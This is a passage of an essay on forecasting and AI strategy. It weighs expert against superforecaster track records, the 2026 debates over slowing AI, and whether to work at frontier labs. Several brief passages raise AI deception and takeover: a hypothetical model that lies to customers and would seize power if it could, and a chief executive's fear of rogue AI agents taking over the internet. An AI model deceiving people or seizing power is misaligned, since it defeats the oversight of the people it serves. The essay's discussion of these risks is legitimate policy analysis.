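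Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the distant future. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Lewis's advice to follow the experts doesn't settle which of these numbers to use, because the experts know more about the dangers and the superforecasters know more about forecasting.

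The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
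| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because AI did better than expected on all four tests for much the same reasons. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. It is more realistic to treat the table as one or two surprises, each of which favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

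The experts' advantage on AI may come from a tendency to expect fast progress in the technology they work on, rather than from knowing more about it. On climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, experts did worse than superforecasters. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

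Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The choice of questions favored the rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

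Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five-sixths of the others. This supports Lewis's argument for averaging, although even the median did no better than assuming the trend would continue.

The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on extinction to trust, but they found almost no relationship between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants did not rate the long-term risks consistently higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did. The officer therefore can't choose between 6% and 1% by checking who did better on the questions settled so far.

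### Almost everyone was too slow

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The panelists have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. One question was about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the progress the median expert predicted by the end of the year had already happened.

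Experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together on how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists rated this in 2025 and again in 2026 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

Most of the panel now expects AI that outperforms a top professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each see an 80% chance that it arrives this century. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates depend on when most panelists will agree that such AI exists, so the panelists are partly predicting their own future judgments.

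The largest error was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but even he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one of these problems by the end of 2027.

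In Todd's review, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were a little too optimistic. Events they predicted would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen. As Lewis warned, biased people can still be the best guide, but the officer might reasonably have ignored these leaders because they had an obvious financial interest in exciting predictions.

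Some individual dissenters also did well. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid progress.

These successes don't show that dissenters can tell when they will be right. In 2001, Yudkowsky also expected AI to advance much faster than most people did, and he was wrong. By 2025, though, dissenters had a measured trend to work from, which he had lacked. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he placed them about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He would have done better by extending the recent trend. That method did as well as the best combined forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and it doesn't require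 deep insights that the experts lack.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on total employment or economic output by now, so not everything has happened faster than expected. Predicting how society will use AI is harder than extending a trend in its test scores.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts were generally well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. But the study found consistent biases in some high-stakes areas.

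The officer can't get around the problem by asking an AI forecaster. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But they also underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%.

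### Predicting an event and predicting an effect

All these scores measure how well people predict what will happen. Whether the licensing campaign helps or harms also depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe once the officer has funded it.

She might ask forecasters for the chance of a catastrophe if the law passes and the chance if it doesn't. Both forecasts could be accurate and still mislead her. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years. Legislators pass a licensing law 60% of the time after an accident and 10% of the time otherwise. The law cuts the risk of a later catastrophe by a quarter in either case, from 20% to 15% after an accident and from 4% to 3% without one.

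The law will then pass in 20% of cases, and most of those will follow an accident. The chance of catastrophe if it passes is

(0.12 × 0.15 + 0.08 × 0.03) / 0.20 = 10.2%

and the chance if it doesn't pass is

(0.08 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.04) / 0.80 = 5.6%.

A forecaster who gave these two numbers would be exactly right. But anyone who took the difference between them as the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk. The law actually reduces the risk, but it looks harmful because legislators mostly pass it when the world has already become more dangerous.

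Forecasters can avoid this mistake by giving separate numbers for worlds with and without an accident. They would have to do the same for anything else that affects both the law and the risk, such as an election or a war. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander points out that this would be absurd to ask of people but fairly easy for AI. The forecast would still not account for a condition that nobody thought to include, and nobody could check the final answer against what happened.

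Alexander also says the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test whether AI can predict effects at all. About a year earlier, it had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse when a question began with "if". It is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. A researcher can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure what that decision caused. This shows which forecasters understand causes within the game, though people can only hope that the same ones will understand the effects of government decisions in Washington.

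### Forecasts that researchers can check

Social scientists can sometimes measure a program's effects by giving it to some people and not to others, often at random, and comparing the results. If experts predict the difference beforehand, we can check whether they know which programs work. Of all the records people have kept, these predictions come closest to measuring how well people judge whether an action helps or harms.

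In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied all 100 projects that researchers posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. People had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the opinions of a small group, such as six people at a foundation.

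DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics' forecasts were slightly more accurate than other people's, but that expertise in the particular field didn't help. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across studies, so a track record was somewhat informative. The forecasters who were most confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate.

In the experiments on estimating quantities, people with accurate first guesses tended to keep them, so confidence seemed to be some guide to accuracy. But when people predicted the effects of programs, which is closer to what the officer is doing, the more confident ones tended to be less accurate. If she feels unusually sure that the campaign will help, she shouldn't count that as a reason to overrule her colleagues. The same goes for any colleague who is unusually sure that it will backfire.

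People who habitually expect large effects can also misjudge whether an action helps or harms. Suppose the officer expects the law to do 10 units of good by slowing down dangerous projects and 6 units of harm by driving companies abroad. If the good turns out to be half as large as she expected and the harm is the same, the net effect falls from +4 to −1. Her colleagues may be overestimating the harm in the same way, so she has reason to check both numbers rather than assume the worst.

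Most of these studies are very different from the AI licensing case. A researcher can compare two groups of people after a few months, while a national law might take years to matter and would affect everyone at once. But the officer could test part of her question. The campaign's organizers could run their advertisements in a random selection of towns, then ask people in those towns and in others what they think about AI safety. Before the results came in, the six colleagues would each predict in writing whether the advertisements would win support or turn people against the cause. Within a few months they would know who had been right about one of the main ways the campaign might backfire, and they would have begun a record of their disagreements. They still wouldn't know whether the law would make a catastrophe less likely.

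## Two disputes in AI strategy

The officer's licensing campaign is a small version of a real dispute over whether people who fear advanced AI should campaign to slow it down or stop it. In 2022, few people in AI safety campaigned for either. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and some members of Congress wanted to ban the most powerful systems. People in AI safety have also argued for years about whether to work at these companies, several of which safety advocates helped found.

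### Why so few people campaigned

Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2022) discusses why people who feared AI weren't fighting AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies. This was the question his readers asked most often about AI safety.

Alexander worried mainly that shaming companies would hurt those most capable of feeling shame. He thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took safety researchers' arguments seriously. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook that cared less about safety. If American laws slowed all of these companies down, the lead would pass to China. Alexander asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He made up the dates and admitted that a much longer delay might change the answer.

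The length of the delay matters a lot. Suppose that a superintelligence built in 2040 would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careful company built it and a 40% chance if a careless company did, and that each further year of safety research lowers the careless company's figure by 3 percentage points. If a campaign puts the careless company in the lead and delays superintelligence by four years, the risk rises from 20% to 28%. If the delay is seven years, the risk falls from 20% to 19%.

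Alexander also feared losing allies. The companies paid for safety teams and let them use the newest models, and most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

That December, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) collected more reasons from months of conversations. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected attempts to regulate AI research to fail and to make enemies of AI researchers. Others thought safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so any slowdown should wait until AI is nearly dangerous. Yudkowsky had written that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

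Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that advanced AI could protect people from other catastrophes, so delaying it would leave them exposed for longer. For example, if those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year and AI would prevent them, a five-year delay adds about half a percentage point of risk. The delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

### Grace's answer

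Grace tentatively favored trying to slow AI down, but said she was undecided about particular efforts. She complained that people had dismissed the idea before thinking about it. She argued that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it too ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one.

She pointed out that people often hold back valuable technologies. Few countries pursue human cloning, for instance, and American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. This is good evidence that people can slow a technology down, but the vaccine ban is a poor argument for doing so.

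Grace also doubted that AI companies and countries were in an ordinary arms race. In her model, two players start with ten units each. Building powerful AI costs one unit, and a player who builds it alone takes everything the other has. But if either player builds it, both might lose everything. Her payoffs imply that a self-interested player should do the following:

| Chance that building AI destroys everything | If the rival builds | If the rival holds off |
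|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold off |
| Above 90% | Hold off | Hold off |

Ten units is a small loss to assign to human extinction. If the players count it as a loss of 1,000 units, the 45% threshold falls to about 0.9%, while the 90% threshold does not change. Most of the range from 0.1% to 50% that Rob Wiblin described then falls in the middle row, where each player should copy the other. Two players who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree to hold off, provided each could check that the other was doing the same.

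A campaign that stops only one player isn't obviously harmful either. With Grace's original payoffs and a 50% risk, that player's expected loss grows from 6 units to 10, but the rival's shrinks from 6 to 1, so their combined expected loss falls from 12 to 11. Someone who cares equally about both players would need a further reason to fear losing the race, such as a rival who is more careless or has worse values.

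Grace built a second model that allows for such differences. In one version, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other player still does best to work only on safety and give up any chance of winning, because half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. If this halves that risk, it falls to 3.5%. Grace doesn't trust the model much, since plausible changes to its inputs can reverse the answer. Still, the model makes it hard to be confident that racing is the safer choice.

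She had simpler replies to some of the other worries. She argued that asking AI researchers to be careful isn't a betrayal, because they don't want to die either, and that people outside AI safety could do the campaigning. She also argued that regulators who misunderstand AI would probably still slow it down, because clumsy rules usually slow things down. They do, but they could slow safety research too.

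Grace also suggested that the less people have thought about a question, the more they should favor actions that usually turn out well. She thought slowing down a dangerous technology fits this description better than winning an arms race. Someone impressed by how much good technology has done could use the same rule to argue against her.

### Whether deference caused the neglect

In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT (2025) tentatively argues that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build AI that could outthink them. On this account, Yudkowsky was the field's best strategic thinker, and his early choices shaped what everyone else worked on.

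For example, when asked in 2016 why they were working on decision theory, TsviBT gave a long explanation of how it might help control AI. TsviBT now wishes they had said that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and they knew math. If people had labeled such views as Yudkowsky's, listeners could have questioned one man's opinion instead of an apparent consensus.

Wei Dai, who has also written about AI risk for many years, replied that the mistake was deferring to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. He listed errors by Yudkowsky that he said were obvious at the time and that he had argued against. Yudkowsky had aimed to build a safe superintelligence first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try. He had thought a small team could win that race while taking the time to be safe. He had overestimated how fast researchers would solve the technical problems, and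 had written so confidently that people deferred to him too much. Wei Dai thought anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions first.

TsviBT answered that each question could take a career, and that newcomers have to rely on someone while they learn. TsviBT had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Wei Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was better at explaining the background to strategic questions than at choosing a strategy, and that people had trusted his choice of strategy because he explained the background well.

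The neglect seems real. Alexander and Grace both described it in 2022, though Grace warned that she saw only part of a large community. It is harder to show that deference caused it. Yudkowsky did discourage hopes of a slowdown, but Alexander's reasons concerned China, careless companies and lost allies, which anyone could have thought of independently. Grace noticed other motives, including a love of technology, a dislike of conflict and the hope of living to see a utopia. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply that borrows Alexander's phrase, observes that safety researchers and the people building AI both want a technological utopia and expect AI to provide it. Shared hopes like these can lead people to the same mistake without any deference.

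Grace found that people tended to move toward her view as she argued with them. This suggests many hadn't examined their reasons closely, which fits TsviBT's account, but they may instead have started deferring to Grace.

Wei Dai is right that nobody needed rare insight to notice the option, since Alexander's readers kept asking about it. But noticing it is easier than knowing it would help. Most of the mistakes on Wei Dai's list are about other things, and people better remember the objections that turned out to be right. He offered to look up his old posts but didn't produce them in the exchange.

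The evidence therefore supports a modest version of each account. People probably copied Yudkowsky more than they admitted, and saying so would have shown how few had checked his strategy. Somebody would still have had to check it, which is what Wei Dai was asking for. Neither account shows that the neglect was a mistake, because nobody knows what a campaign in 2010 or 2016 would have achieved.

### From essays to Congress

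Slowing down AI became a much more common goal soon after Grace's essay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but the companies didn't stop.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop ways of slowing AI. They wanted the option for later and didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

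In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. A few days later Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed that AI development should slow down.

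Politicians joined in. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) describes a meeting where left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both called for stronger oversight. A week later Sanders helped introduce a bill on AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. But *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News) describes House Democrats asking the Speaker, apparently without much hope, to delay a recess until Congress passed some safeguards.

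In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues that American voters now want a pause in AI development. In the November elections, 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, and Krueger cites polls in which people of all political views favored a pause. The polls are better evidence than the ballot measures, since people may vote against a data center because of their power bills. Krueger campaigns for a pause, so he is not a neutral judge of how popular it is.

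Some of the fears from 2022 now look exaggerated. Byrnes expected a campaign to turn AI researchers against safety advocates, but more than a thousand people at AI companies signed the July letter. They included the chief scientist of Meta, formerly Facebook, which was Alexander's example of a careless company. Grace's claim that it isn't very hard to convince people of the danger has held up well.

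AI could still become a partisan issue. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and a leading House Democrat wants a pause at the top of her party's agenda. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power in Anthropic. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. A slowdown could be a good idea even if they are right, but when three chief executives agree within a day and might all gain from it, their views shouldn't count as three independent assessments.

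China also remains a problem. Krueger and 25 other researchers have proposed replacing today's AI chips with chips that can only run approved models, so that nobody could use the new chips to train stronger models. They estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If so, rivals could check on each other, and Grace's model suggests that many of them would then have reason to hold off, though no government has tried the plan.

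### Advice for a funder in 2022

Suppose the officer had received a proposal for a national slowdown campaign in August 2022. If she had followed the consensus in AI safety, she would have refused it. Gregory Lewis might have told her to ask a wider group of experts, but this would not have helped much. In surveys, machine-learning researchers had given a median estimate of a 5% to 10% chance that AI would cause extinction. That is a strong reason to take the problem seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether a campaign would make it better or worse.

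Trusting her own view, she would have funded the campaign if she thought like Grace and refused if she thought like Byrnes. Grace and Byrnes had both considered the arguments and reached their own conclusions.

If she had held back because others objected, she would have refused the national campaign and argued for it inside the field, much as Grace did in her essay. That would have been sensible, because the possible damage was large and hard to undo. But the absence of other campaigns was weak evidence that a campaign would do harm, since, according to Grace, people avoided the subject.

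If she had suspended judgment about the campaign's total effects, she would have had no reason based on them to fund it or refuse it. She might have chosen a narrower goal, such as reducing the risk over the next twenty years, and asked whether the campaign would help with that.

Events since then don't show which advice was best. Much of the change in opinion in 2026 probably came from several serious AI incidents and a researcher's resignation, and nobody knows whether an earlier campaign would have sped up that change or used up the public's patience. In November 2026 Krueger was still urging the next Congress to pass a pause. If it does, and a less careful country takes the lead and causes a disaster, Alexander's warning will look wise. If the pause instead leads to an international agreement that gives researchers time to make AI safe, people will wonder why the field waited so long.

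### Companies founded to make AI safer

Opponents of a campaign in 2022 wanted to stay on friendly terms with AI companies, partly because people who were worried about AI had founded the best ones. Alexander recounted this history in the same post. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind. Alexander guessed that its founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place, where they could check for dangers without having to race anyone. OpenAI's founders also said they were worried about AI, but they probably started a race with DeepMind by founding a second company. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative, and raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists.

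Each group could argue that if someone was going to lead, it should be people who cared about safety. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* grants that strengthening a company might be good if the company behaves responsibly or improves the industry's habits, but warns that this can't be true of every company at once. The warning is worth taking seriously because people at each company have an obvious motive to think theirs is the exception.

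Whether another company helps also depends on which danger is greater. In *Quotes*, the AI policy expert Helen Toner explains that a few companies can coordinate more easily than many and are easier for governments to regulate, but a few companies with extremely powerful technology would hold a dangerous amount of power. Founding Anthropic may have made an agreement to slow down harder to reach, but a takeover by one company less likely.

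### Taking the job

People who would never found an AI company may still want to work at one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* advises that some roles there may be among the best for reducing the risks, because much important safety, security and governance work happens inside these companies. Koehler (2024), introducing an update to the guide, wrote that events over the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about this advice. Its overall view was that "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role and the company.

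The answer often depends on who would take the job otherwise. Suppose a safety researcher at a company would do 2 units of good by making its AI safer and 3 units of harm by helping it advance faster. If the job would otherwise stay unfilled, taking it does 1 unit of net harm. But if the company would otherwise hire someone who does the same 3 units of harm and only half a unit of good, that hire would do 2.5 units of net harm, so she does 1.5 units of good by taking the job instead. Some people use this argument to defend even jobs that directly advance AI. It works less well for founders, because without them their company may never exist.

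Critics think safety work at these companies can backfire. Company leaders will probably refuse to release an AI with a serious problem they understand. Wei Dai argues that solving such a problem can do harm, because the company then releases the AI sooner, leaving less time to find problems its leaders don't understand. Suppose a company won't release a model that often lies to customers. A researcher who fixes this in one year instead of three makes the model more honest, but also takes away two years in which someone might have discovered that it would seize power if it could.

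Holden Karnofsky has described other ways safety research could go wrong. A method that only partly works could make people think they have solved the problem, or draw them away from a method that would have worked. A small group of people could also use better control over AI to take power. These risks apply to research outside the companies too, but a company can use a researcher's method more quickly.

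Jobs at AI companies also have less direct downsides. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, a critic asks an adviser whether recommending such jobs lends the companies a charity's good name. If it does, the recommendation itself could do harm, as could the people who follow it. Researchers can do important safety work elsewhere, such as at METR, Apollo Research or government institutes that test AI for dangerous abilities.

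Grace doubted that it matters much who turns on a dangerous AI. She thought people overrate the value of having someone who shares their values in charge, but added that she would still give a lot to be in the room.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice while in a job much like the officer's. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, studying how much was at stake in advanced AI, when he left to join Anthropic. He published a long explanation of his reasons. His decision is some evidence for joining, since few people had studied the dangers for longer. It is weaker evidence that other people should join, because they would do different work.

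### What insiders did in 2026

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and later decided to leave the industry altogether. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Two well-informed people can agree about how dangerous a company's work is and still disagree about whether it is better to work there.

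The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, which is new evidence that good intentions erode. A researcher who had joined because of that pledge would have had good reason to reconsider that decision.

New evidence also suggests that insiders can have influence. When Amodei called for a slowdown, his rivals responded publicly within a day, which they might not have done for the head of a small research institute. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do this too. Coxon's warning reached so many people partly because he had worked at the companies he criticized.

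This evidence is consistent with both views. Critics can say that Amodei was asking for help with a race his own company had sped up, while defenders can say that the race would have happened anyway, with no leading developer asking to slow it down. Settling this would require knowing how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic and how careful the remaining companies would have been.

### Advice for founders and applicants

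The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic could find many supporters. Anyone who judged the consensus by what safety-minded people invested in would have concluded in 2022 that Anthropic was a good idea. But investors who copied one another, or who all trusted the same few founders, added little independent evidence. In 2024, 80,000 Hours more cautiously advised applicants to consider some safety roles and look closely at the company. An applicant who followed this advice would also have needed to know the reasons for it to tell when a broken pledge should change her mind.

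Carlsmith joined Anthropic and Coxon left it, each trusting their own view. Both had access to information that most outsiders lacked. Neither has a record of earlier predictions about what happens when safety-minded people join such companies, and neither choice shows that the other was a mistake.

The argument for holding back would have applied most strongly to founding a company. Any group with enough confidence and money could start one, and the race that follows is hard to undo, so the most optimistic founders may decide for everyone. The argument is much weaker against taking an ordinary job, because a researcher can resign, as Coxon did, and the company can usually hire someone else.

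Coxon's public resignation was itself an irreversible action that one person could take alone. His colleagues could have warned the world in the same way, and someone following the principle of conformity would have asked why they hadn't. Their silence would have been a reason for him to stay quiet if they thought a public warning would do harm, but not if they were only afraid of losing their jobs.

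An applicant who suspended judgment about the effects of working at an AI company would have had to decide on other grounds. She could refuse to help build something she thought might kill everyone, or to work for people who had broken a promise to stop. She could also take the job because she had promised a friend to help with a particular safety project.
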